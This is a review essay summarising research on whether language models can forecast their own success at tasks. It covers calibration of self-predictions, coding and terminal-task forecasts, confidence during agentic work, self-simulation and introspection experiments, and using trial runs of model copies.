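A language model can estimate its chance of success at a task without running any rollouts, so researchers can collect thousands of forecasts with little compute. They can then run the same model on the tasks and count how often it succeeds. Forecasts from most tested models distinguish easier tasks from harder ones to some extent, but these models succeed far less often than they predict.

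### Training a model to predict whether it knows an answer

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, measured how often language models of up to 52 billion parameters answered each of many trivia questions correctly in 30 attempts. They then added an extra output to each model and trained the model to predict this success rate from the question alone. On new trivia questions, the largest model's forecasts were well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86.

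The forecasts also changed with information in the prompt. For a question asking which US state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model's forecast of answering correctly was 18%. When the researchers added a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the forecast rose to 78%.

Calibration carried over poorly to new kinds of task. A model trained only on trivia could separate the arithmetic problems it would solve from those it wouldn't (AUROC 0.93), but it was much worse at predicting when it would correctly fill in a missing word in a story (0.61) or write a working Python function (0.69). Its forecasts on new tasks were mostly too low. Training on all four kinds of task raised the AUROC on a fifth kind, mathematical word problems, from 0.62 to 0.75, but the forecasts for those problems were then too high.

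A model can forecast its own success well by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To check for this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models trained on different collections of text. The first model's average forecast was 46% on the 650 questions that only it answered correctly, and 41% on the 826 that only the second model did. The second model's corresponding averages were 48% and 41%. The forecasts therefore contained a little information specific to each model.

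### Coding tasks forecast in advance

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to forecast their own success on 1,140 short Python tasks. The models, from 2024 and 2025, were Meta's Llama models, OpenAI's models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1, and Anthropic's Claude models up to Sonnet 4.5. The researchers told each model not to solve the problem, warned that failing it later would be a very costly mistake, and asked for only a percentage. The model attempted the task in a separate session.

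Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at ranking tasks by how likely they were to succeed. In the Llama and GPT families, models with greater general ability did not make better forecasts. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell with each step up in ability and the rankings seemed to improve, although most Claude models still ranked tasks less well than several Llama and GPT models.

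### Learning from failure

In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row. Each contract was a coding task that paid a dollar for a correct program and cost a dollar for an incorrect one. The model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the program and was told whether the program was correct. The record of all earlier contracts remained in the model's context.

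The researchers built 512 sequences of contracts from 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that none of them had. Half of the contracts were solvable, so a model that accepted everything would earn nothing on average, while one with perfect judgement would earn $4.50 from nine contracts.

All the models stayed overconfident, even after repeated failures. GPT-4.1's forecasts barely changed, and its profit remained near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its forecasts a little but accepted far fewer contracts, taking about half from the fifth onward. Its profits rose although its discrimination did not improve. Other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end.

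A model can profit from being selective even if it ranks tasks only moderately well. Suppose each success earns $1, each failure loses $1, and half of all contracts would succeed, so that accepting every contract earns nothing on average. If the model accepts only the contracts it rates most likely to succeed, and 65% of these do, it earns an average of 0.65 − 0.35 = $0.30 per accepted contract.

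Each model's decisions were consistent with its forecasts. It accepted nearly all contracts above some confidence threshold and declined nearly all below it. An agent that is indifferent between accepting and declining at a confidence of p weighs a one-dollar loss p/(1 − p) times as heavily as a one-dollar gain. At a threshold of 0.5 it weighs the two equally, and at 0.7 it weighs the loss 2.3 times as heavily. All the models weighed losses more heavily than gains. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models decided approximately rationally but overestimated their chances of success.

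Some of this consistency may come from the format, because each model wrote its probability and then its decision in the same short reply. The high thresholds could come from the prompt's instruction to decline any contract the model wasn't confident about. A high threshold is also sensible for an agent that overestimates its chances. If it succeeds only half the time when it forecasts 80%, it should decline any contract it rates below 80%.

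People seem to learn from a poor performance more readily than language models do. In *Quantifying uncert-AInty* (2025), Trent Cash, Daniel Oppenheimer and colleagues gave both the same tasks, including answering trivia questions and identifying sketches, and had them estimate their scores before and after. Both tended to be overconfident, and the models' estimates were about as accurate as people's or slightly better. But people lowered their estimates after doing badly, and the models generally did not. Google's Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards put its score at about 14.

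The two experiments tested different abilities. The models that became more cautious in the contracts experiment had read the result of every contract they accepted, whereas the models in the comparison with people had to detect their own mistakes.

### Confidence while the work goes on

An agent that works on a task for many steps should be able to improve its forecast as it learns more. Barkan and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects. Ten models could each make up to 70 tool calls per task, such as running a command or editing a file. After every call, the model estimated its chance of solving the problem.

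All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. If their forecasts had stayed calibrated, their average confidence over all tasks would have stayed level, because drops on tasks that went badly would have balanced rises on the others. Instead, their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve and more slowly on tasks they would fail. Their discrimination, or ability to tell these two groups of tasks apart, therefore improved over the early steps, but it later fell below its starting level. Several models recovered when the researchers asked for a final estimate after the work was done.

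As they progressed, most of the OpenAI models became slightly better at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail, but only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became substantially less overconfident. Models that could reason at length before each step did not predict their success any better than models that could not.

Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite trend in models from around the end of 2025. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection in which the correct change averages 107 lines across four files. Depending on the condition, a separate copy of the same model made each forecast after reading the task and the code, the record of an unfinished attempt, or the finished patch (the proposed code change).

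| Average forecast of success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Reviewing the finished patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Reviewing the patch for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

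The models' confidence fell as they worked, but by about as much on attempts that would succeed as on those that would fail. The average forecasts for the two groups stayed within about 5 percentage points of each other. Claude's confidence fell slightly further on the successful attempts (46 points versus 38). Gemini was a partial exception. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but with only 22 successes, the rise could easily be due to chance.

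Differences between the prompts may explain why confidence rose in one study and fell in the other. Barkan and colleagues asked the working model for a status update. Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy to evaluate someone's unfinished work and told it to look for signs of confusion, which most long attempts contain. A finished patch doesn't show the false starts, which may be why confidence jumped again at the end.

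Even a useful forecast made during a task may reflect little more than how long the task has taken, because agents often get stuck on tasks they go on to fail. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, studied a small 2024 model, Qwen2.5-7B, on household tasks, text games and online shopping. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.58, while a formula using only the step number and output length reached 0.79 to 0.86. Barkan and colleagues told their models after each step how many tool calls they had used, so those forecasts could also have relied on how long the task had taken.

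### Forecasting beforehand or reviewing afterwards

Kaddour and colleagues found a slight tendency for models to judge a task better before anyone has started it than once the patch is finished, the opposite of what one might expect.

| AUROC | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Reviewing the finished patch | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
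| Reviewing the patch for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The differences are small compared with the uncertainty. Claude's 95% interval runs from 0.49 to 0.78 for forecasts made beforehand and from 0.42 to 0.67 for reviews. Forecasts made beforehand did better than reviews for all three models, but all three results come from the same 100 tasks.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the agent started, the model gave a 45% chance of success because the agent would have to know the exact name of an option in other software. The reviewer saw a tidy patch and raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

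Reviewing does help on some other tasks. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after they answered questions. The AUROC rose from 0.61 before answering to 0.77 afterwards on mathematics problems, but did not improve on logic questions. Working through a calculation can reveal uncertain steps, whereas a patch can look right and still break something elsewhere in the program. The reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' study also couldn't run code, so they had to judge the patch by reading it.

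Asking reviewers to look for bugs before giving a probability reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 percentage points. In a library catalogue project, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line patch an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new information, and gave the patch a 25% chance. The patch failed. Reviews that look for bugs cost about $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for ordinary reviews.

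Lowering a model's forecasts is more useful if the reduction falls mainly on patches that fail. The bug-finding prompt lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence almost equally on failing patches (12 points) and successful ones (11 points). Its forecasts still had an expected calibration error of 0.30, compared with 0.01 after Platt scaling. Gemini's confidence fell by 18 points on failing patches and 5 on successful ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. The prompt may have helped these two models recognise failures, but for both models the difference between failing and successful patches could be due to chance.

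None of these methods did as well as forecasting each model's overall success rate for every task. GPT-5.2-Codex would have had a Brier score of 0.23 if it had always forecast its rate of 35%, compared with 0.31 for its best method. Claude would have scored 0.20 instead of 0.26, and Gemini 0.17 instead of 0.51. The models could not have known these rates because they had no record of their past results on such tasks, but a user who had kept a record would have been better off ignoring their forecasts of how many tasks would succeed.

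On 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini both rated GPT's patches as more likely to succeed than Gemini's, so favouring one's own work does not explain the overconfidence. GPT gave its own patches an average chance of 74% and Gemini's 51%. Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%.

### Newer models

Results from the second half of 2026 still mostly show overconfidence, though its size varies widely. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, with two models small enough to run on a personal device. The tasks required typing commands into a computer terminal, for example to configure a server. Each model estimated its chance of success five times from the task description alone, and the researchers averaged the estimates. Each model then attempted every task up to 32 times, which let the researchers estimate its real chance of success on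 each task.

| | GLM-5.2 | Tmax-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier tasks: forecast | 86% | 77% | 80% |
| Easier tasks: actual | 73% | 55% | 42% |
| Harder tasks: forecast | 77% | 56% | 63% |
| Harder tasks: actual | 62% | 32% | 22% |

All three models lowered their forecasts for the harder set of tasks by almost as much as their success rates fell, but they were much worse at judging their own level of success. Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training on terminal tasks, succeeds more often than the original model but gives slightly lower forecasts.

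GLM-5.2 was the least overconfident, partly because it is the most capable. If both models had forecast 80% on every easier task, GLM-5.2 would have been overconfident by 7 points and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. Testing a model on tasks it usually completes can therefore make its forecasts look better than they are. GLM-5.2's Brier score on the easier tasks was 0.21, slightly worse than the 0.20 it would have scored by forecasting its average success rate of 73% for every task.

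Forecasts were much further off on research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that combines geometry with calculus. They told the model to choose only conjectures it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. They then removed 13 that were already solved or had no clear formulation. By September 1, 2026, the model had solved nine of the remaining 87, or 10%, compared with its average forecast of 62%.

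| Forecast | Conjectures | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The forecasts ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.71. A mathematician who tried only the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 75% would have found four of the nine solutions. But there were only nine successes, and five came from two groups of related problems, so the true AUROC could be much lower or higher.

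Part of the overconfidence comes from how the model chose the problems. A model that searches a whole field for problems it expects to solve will tend to pick ones whose difficulty it has underestimated. This is the optimizer's curse again, though it is unlikely to explain the 51-point gap on its own. An agent that chooses its own projects would be subject to the same bias.

At least one recent model usually underrates its own work. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to score their finished work from 0 to 100, Claude Opus 5 typically guessed more than 10 points too low, and gave 86 to two programs that scored 99.5 and 96.7, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave scores in the mid-90s to several programs that passed fewer than half of the hidden tests. But on one very large program that went badly, both models guessed about 70 when the true scores were 7 and 14.5. Again, this is what one would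 expect if the guesses stay too close to a typical score.

None of these studies measured forecasts of success by Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra or Google's Gemini 4. GPT-6 Astra's forecasts of how long tasks would take don't show how well it predicts success. Since Opus 4.8 overrated its own work and Opus 5 usually underrated its own, the newest models may not be as overconfident as those of 2025, and some may not be overconfident at all.

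### Simulating the attempt or judging its difficulty

If a task requires only thinking, simulating an attempt faithfully would mean making the attempt. For example, a model that works through a mathematics problem to predict whether it can solve it has already succeeded or failed by the time it finishes. Researchers who want a forecast therefore try to keep the model from starting on the problem. The prompt in *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol* (2026) describes the task as evaluating a problem's difficulty and includes the warning, "If you start solving the problem, you are failing the task."

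Barkan and colleagues also switched off hidden reasoning in their first two experiments, so the models had to reply at once with a percentage and could not write out even one imagined attempt first. The computation that produces the number might still include a rough prediction of what the model would write. Whether models can predict their own answers in this way is a separate question from whether they can predict success.

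A model could produce most of these results just by judging how hard each task was. In the contracts experiment, either all the models or none of them could solve each task, so a model didn't need to know anything about itself. Suvarna and colleagues give an example where self-knowledge would have mattered. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B each forecast an 88% chance of completing a task about a server that checks users' identities. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

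Hathidara separates the two abilities by comparing several attempts at the same task, which are all equally difficult. After training to predict its results, the small agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it had much more trouble telling which of its attempts at a given task would succeed. Before the first step, the attempts have not yet diverged, so even a perfect simulator could only give them all the same, correct probability of success.

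Models come closest to simulating a task when they have room to think about how the work would go. The forecaster that flagged the name of a browser option had identified a specific step at which the attempt could fail. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra gave its highest forecast, 90%, to a conjecture that it could reduce to a set of inequalities, but it then couldn't prove them. Like the students who planned an essay without allowing for interruptions, it had a route to the solution but gave too little weight to the chance that one part would not work. Neither example involved running many attempts and counting the successes, however, and the reasoning models that Barkan and colleagues tested on long software tasks forecast no better than the other models, even though they had room to imagine the next steps.

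Instead of simulating, a language model could make several real attempts in a safe copy of the environment and count how many succeed. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model was better at judging whether one of its short answers was correct after seeing five answers it had given to the same question, although this helped less with longer answers such as programs. A model using this approach would still need a reliable test for success. In one of the terminal tasks, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded once in 32 attempts, but on review it judged 31 of them successful. Counting those would have given a forecast of 97%, while its forecast from the task description alone was 18%, much closer to its real success rate of 3%.

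## Tests of whether a language model can simulate itself

In self-simulation, a language model works out internally what it would do and bases its prediction on the result. A model that could do this could forecast its success without relying on surface cues. Qwen3.5-9B might then have predicted that it would fail the server task, instead of giving the same forecast as the more capable GLM-5.2.

To predict its success by simulating itself, a model must predict its answer and then judge whether that answer is correct. A model that would name Sydney as the capital of Australia could predict that answer perfectly and still wrongly judge it correct. Simulating the full range of its answers, and how often it would give each, would help more. If it would answer Canberra 60% of the time and Sydney 40%, its success rate can't be above 60%, because at most one of the answers is correct. Most experiments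 have tested only the first step, whether a model can predict its own answer.

### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) designed the test that much of the later research responds to. They gave a model an unfinished sentence, such as "Near the summits of Mount", and asked what the second letter of its continuation would be. If the model would continue with "Fuji", the right answer is "u". They also asked whether it would give an even number or choose the option that brings more wealth. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then checked its answers by running the model on the original prompts.

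At first, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained a second model to predict the first from the same kind of examples. On sets of prompts that had not appeared in training, each model predicted itself better than the model trained to predict it did. If predictions depended only on the training examples, there should have been no such consistent advantage.

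| Model whose answers were predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more examples would probably not have closed the gap. The older GPT-3.5's advantage at predicting itself was less than one percentage point.

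The training examples gave only each model's most likely answer, but the trained models' predictions also reflected how likely their other answers were. In one test with the names of animals, training on its own answers reduced a model's average error in these probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, while training on another model's answers reduced it only to 21.3. In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Where its answers had changed, its self-predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%, although it had not been trained to predict its new behaviour.

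Binder and colleagues conclude that the models have privileged access, meaning information about themselves that an outside observer with the same inputs lacks. They suggest that the models get this information by simulating themselves, computing "Fuji" and then extracting its second letter before writing anything.

The ability was narrow, however. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of their response. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether they would abandon an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

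Task length matters because a language model runs its whole network once for each token it writes. One run may be enough to work out a word and its second letter, but it is very unlikely to be enough to simulate a software repair, which takes thousands of tokens and depends on what the tools return. Even if Binder and colleagues are right about the mechanism, it would not work for the long tasks for which agents most need forecasts.

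### Similar models and cues in the input

A model might predict itself best simply because no other model resembles it as closely. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested this with 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers their training started from. The researchers measured which of two sentences a model preferred by comparing the probabilities it gave them, then asked it which was better English. A model's stated preferences matched the actual preferences of a near copy about as well as they matched its own. Both matches were weak, with correlations of at most 0.25. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, also found no advantage for a model in predicting itself.

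These models had no training in self-prediction, so the result does not refute that of Binder and colleagues. But their experiment used Llama and GPT-4o, which differ much more than two near copies do, so it can't rule out that similarity explains the advantage in self-prediction.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can identify their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly they choose words. Models asked to write a "crazy" sentence nearly always reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting, and those asked for a factual sentence reported a low one. Models judged their own temperature no better than other models did from the same sentence, and neither did better than chance.

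Some apparent self-knowledge can also come from the input. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined an experiment in which models seemed to read their own activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. The original researchers sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, then gave the model some labelled examples and asked it to label new ones. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier that used only the words, before the network had processed them, and it did at least as well as the model. When they made the labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell to about what it would get by always choosing the more common label. Their classifiers also matched models in a second experiment, about how strongly a model favoured a fact over a prompt that contradicted it.

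Some newer results favour privileged access. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, including stronger models. But the other models all came from different families, so similarity could again explain the difference. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the findings. It suggests that models predict themselves better than they predict others because they can use the concepts they have learned, but that this does not show awareness of their own processing.

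### Simulation without introspection

Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in the strong sense requires more than privileged access. The model must also represent something about its own states, for example that it guessed an answer. Self-simulation doesn't require this. A model that computes "Fuji" and then extracts the "u" has performed two ordinary processing steps, which no more involve examining its own thoughts than detecting an angry tone in a review does.

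This distinction doesn't matter for forecasting. Suppose a model works out the program it would write and detects that it crashes on an empty list. A low forecast is then justified, whether or not the model represents anything about its own thinking. The forecast doesn't require privileged access either. Under the definition by Song, Lederman and colleagues, a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same amount of computation. An outsider who can run the same model could also find the crash, but the model's forecast would be just as accurate.

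When a model forecasts its own success, self-simulation seems to improve only slightly on the alternatives. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether they and each other would answer questions correctly. Neither had an advantage at predicting itself, even before seeing an answer.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for such an advantage inside three small models. They trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations as it read the question or another model's. Classifiers using the model's own activations generally did no better. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a classifier could predict one model's success by detecting whether the other would succeed.

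The researchers therefore also looked at just the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, the model's own activations now gave better predictions than another model's, although the AUROC typically rose by only about 0.02 when the comparison included a larger model. They gave no advantage in mathematics, which makes sense if models remember different facts but find the same calculations hard. The classifiers show that the information exists, but not that a model can use it in a forecast.

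*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. Twelve model configurations predicted how often they would behave in certain ways across nine evaluations, one of which measured how often they answered correctly in different subjects. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual rates.

| Basis of the prediction | All evaluations | Correct answers by subject |
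|---|---|---|
| The model's view of itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| The model's view of itself, after seeing the exact questions | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| The model's view of AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Other models' views of themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Other models' measured results | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Asking a model about itself was no more informative than asking it about AI agents in general. This is unsurprising for correct answers, because nearly all the reliable variation was common to all the models, so self-knowledge could add little. But the models also failed to predict the behaviours on which they differed most. A developer who wants to know which subjects a new model will do badly on would learn more from similar models' scores than from asking it.

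Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour, as Binder and colleagues had done. The models got better at the kind of prediction they practised, but the training also changed their behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. The researchers suggest that the gains were narrow because training can connect a prediction to the computation a model does when it answers a prompt, but the model never computes its success rate over many prompts in the same way and can only memorise it.

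### Avoiding an answer it cannot see

A model might be able to use a prediction of its own answer even if it can't report one. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) tested this with the Second Chance Game. Ackerman showed a model a multiple-choice question it had answered earlier, without showing its answer, then told it, truthfully or not, that the answer had been wrong and asked for a different one. A model can avoid repeating its answer if it can predict what that answer was.

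Models also change some answers whenever the wording of a prompt changes, so Ackerman ran a neutral version in which the earlier answer had been "lost in transmission". Suppose a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 60% in the game. Perfect self-prediction would raise the rate by 80 percentage points, from 20% to 100%. The model's rate rose by 40 points, so its score is 40 out of 80, or 0.5. Many models scored above zero, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

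A model could also score above zero by choosing at random, by picking an option it finds implausible, or by becoming more erratic. Ackerman could rule out all three explanations on both sets of questions only for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. For example, when GPT-4.1 changed its answer, it switched to the option it had originally ranked second most likely 57% of the time on science questions and 71% on factual ones, according to an interim report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?* Choosing at random among the other three options would have given 33%.

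Models were more likely to change answers they had been unsure of. This is odd if they were simulating themselves, because the answers they were sure of should have been the easiest to predict and avoid. A simpler explanation could be that the prompt makes a model's top answer slightly less likely, so the model switches only when another option was almost as likely.

In Ackerman's second test, the Delegate Game, a model could answer a question or delegate it to a teammate. Many models were more likely to delegate questions they had previously got wrong, even after Ackerman controlled for features such as length and topic, but the correlation between delegating and earlier errors never exceeded about 0.3. Some relied on misleading cues. For example, several were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on those. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5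 raised the team's score above what the better player would have achieved alone, and only on two of the four question sets, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points.

### Pretending not to know something

Some self-forecasts require a model to imagine knowing less than it does. For example, an agent that hands a task to a new session has to predict what that session will do without the current conversation. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested this ability on 65 decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. Each decision had eight versions with different combinations of the applicant's race and gender, and one version that left both out. A model's answer to that version shows what it would have decided without the information.

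The researchers compared answers by the log-odds of "yes" over "no". A difference of 1.34 raises a probability from 50% to 79%.

| Average distance from the answer given without the information | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Told not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Told to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Asked what it would decide if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
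| Told to consider only a redacted text in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

When asked to simulate not having the information, the models gave the answers furthest from those they gave when they really didn't have it. Part of the increase in this difference may reflect firmer answers rather than different ones, since a rise from 95% to 99.9% also counts as a difference of about 4. But the request also made Qwen more likely to say yes, particularly where it would have said no without the information. The instructions reduced some of the average differences between groups, so the models may have been adjusting their answers towards what seemed fair instead of predicting what they would have said.

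Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model, which cannot see the conversation. When the models were asked what they would decide if they didn't know the applicant's race and gender, GPT-4.1 used the tool 35% of the time and Qwen 8%. GPT-4.1's prompts to the copy never stated the applicant's race or gender, but 18% of them contained pronouns that revealed the gender. Sometimes a model left out the question, as if the copy could read the earlier conversation.

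When the researchers gave each model answers from a copy of itself whose prompt had the information properly redacted, both models usually adopted them. This method brought their decisions closer than any other to the ones they made without that information, and the decisions no longer significantly favoured any group.

In a similar experiment on disputes between a user and someone else, the models did not always follow the copy's verdict. GPT-4.1 followed it 83% of the time when the verdict favoured the user and 76% when it did not. An agent might likewise be more likely to accept the result of a trial run when it succeeds than when it fails, although the experiment did not involve forecasts of success.

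People have no equivalent of this tool, since someone who has seen the exam questions cannot consult a version of themselves who hasn't. Christian and Mazor cite research on hindsight bias, in which people who know an outcome misjudge what they would have thought without that knowledge, even when they have an incentive to pretend ignorance. A practice attempt may also leave a person more skilled or more tired, whereas a copy's attempt leaves the original model unchanged.

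### Running a copy before the real attempt

A model that can run copies of itself can predict its success rate by counting how many of the copies succeed, without simulating itself internally. This removes one source of error in a rollout, the difference between the simulated actor and the real one, because the copies are the same model.

Trial runs can take a lot of computation, however. Binder and colleagues note that for their simple tasks, one could just run the model instead of asking it to predict itself. An agent can likewise skip the forecast for any task it can safely attempt and check, because the first successful trial completes the task. Twenty trial runs take 20 times as much computation as a single task, but they add only 2% to a batch of 1,000 similar tasks.

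Forecasts are most useful before actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a database or sending a payment, but a copy must not take these actions during a trial run. It has to practise in a simulated environment, which is itself a world model and can be wrong. For example, if the simulated payment service never times out, the trial runs will miss any failures caused by timeouts.

Randomness limits what the trials can show. Models usually generate text partly at random, so two copies can take different paths from the same prompt. If copies succeed half the time, then after one successful trial the next attempt is still as likely to fail as to succeed. Even 20 successes in 20 trials are not very reassuring, because a model that fails 14% of the time would produce such a run about 5% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 trials without a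 failure.

The trials must also closely match the real task. Blandfort and Pawar ran models on newly generated scenarios that resembled the real ones. The rates of behaviour in these scenarios had an average correlation of only 0.14 with the models' real behaviour, although the correlation reached 0.56 in an evaluation of harmful behaviour by agents. The correlation was 0.01 for the rate of correct answers in each subject, perhaps because the new questions did not vary in difficulty the way the real ones did. Showing the real questions to the model that wrote the scenarios did not help.

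Small differences in the prompt can change a model's answers. In Ackerman's Delegate Game, nearly 30% of the answers models gave differed from their earlier answers to the same questions, although the game gave them no reason to change. A copy therefore needs the same instructions, tools and conversation history as the agent it stands in for. A copy that recognises a trial as a test may also behave differently from one that believes the task is real.

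An agent that reads how its copies failed has information they lacked. If four of ten copies fail because they overlook the same setting, the forecast is 60%, but an agent that then checks the setting may succeed much more often.

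## Trials of ways to improve self-forecasts

An agent that can safely run copies of itself can check its forecast directly. People and most agents can't do this, so researchers have tried other corrections. Some lower every forecast by about the same amount. This is enough to help an overconfident agent budget, but an agent choosing between tasks needs a correction that mainly lowers its forecasts for the tasks it will fail.

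### Giving agents a simulator

When an agent with a learned world model does badly, the cause may be the model's predictions or the agent's use of them. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) ruled out the first cause by giving nine vision-language models an exact copy of their surroundings. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake, finding a target in a building, handling objects with a robot arm and pushing boxes onto marked squares. At each turn, the agent could try an action in the copy and see its true result, or carry it out for real.

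| Model | Attempts with any simulation | Success without the copy | Success with the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |

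Six models did worse with the copy, one did the same and two did slightly better. The reported rates imply 684 attempts per model, so the gains of one or two points could be due to chance, but Llama-4-Maverick's eight-point loss probably is not. Average success fell further on all four tasks when the researchers made the agents simulate before every action.

The copy's predictions were always right, so the agents must have used them poorly. They repeated actions, kept re-planning without moving, or misread the simulated result. They also tended to test a single guess instead of comparing several. Part of the loss may simply be due to the published procedure, in which a simulated action uses up one of the agent's limited turns and leaves fewer for real moves.

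For questions about pictures, the simulator was a video generator. GPT-5 never used it, and most models' accuracy hardly changed. Flawed images could explain some of the errors on these questions, so the tasks where the simulator was an exact copy of the environment are the better test. No agent had to state a probability, but one that misreads a correct preview is unlikely to forecast accurately.

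A simulator can help if a fixed procedure determines when to use it and how to score the results. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* tests this in text-based household games. At every step, the system tried the agent's four proposed actions in a copy of the game and carried out the one whose result a trained critic network rated most promising. The agent succeeded 70.4% of the time, compared with 56.9% when it took a majority vote among its four proposals. With a learned world model in place of the copy, it succeeded 66.4% of the time.

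The critic's forecasts were still weak, ordering only 57% of 195 pairs of actions correctly, and 71% among the quarter of pairs whose estimates differed most. But a slight advantage at each step can add up over a 40-step game, so forecasts can improve an agent's choices even when they are not accurate enough to report.

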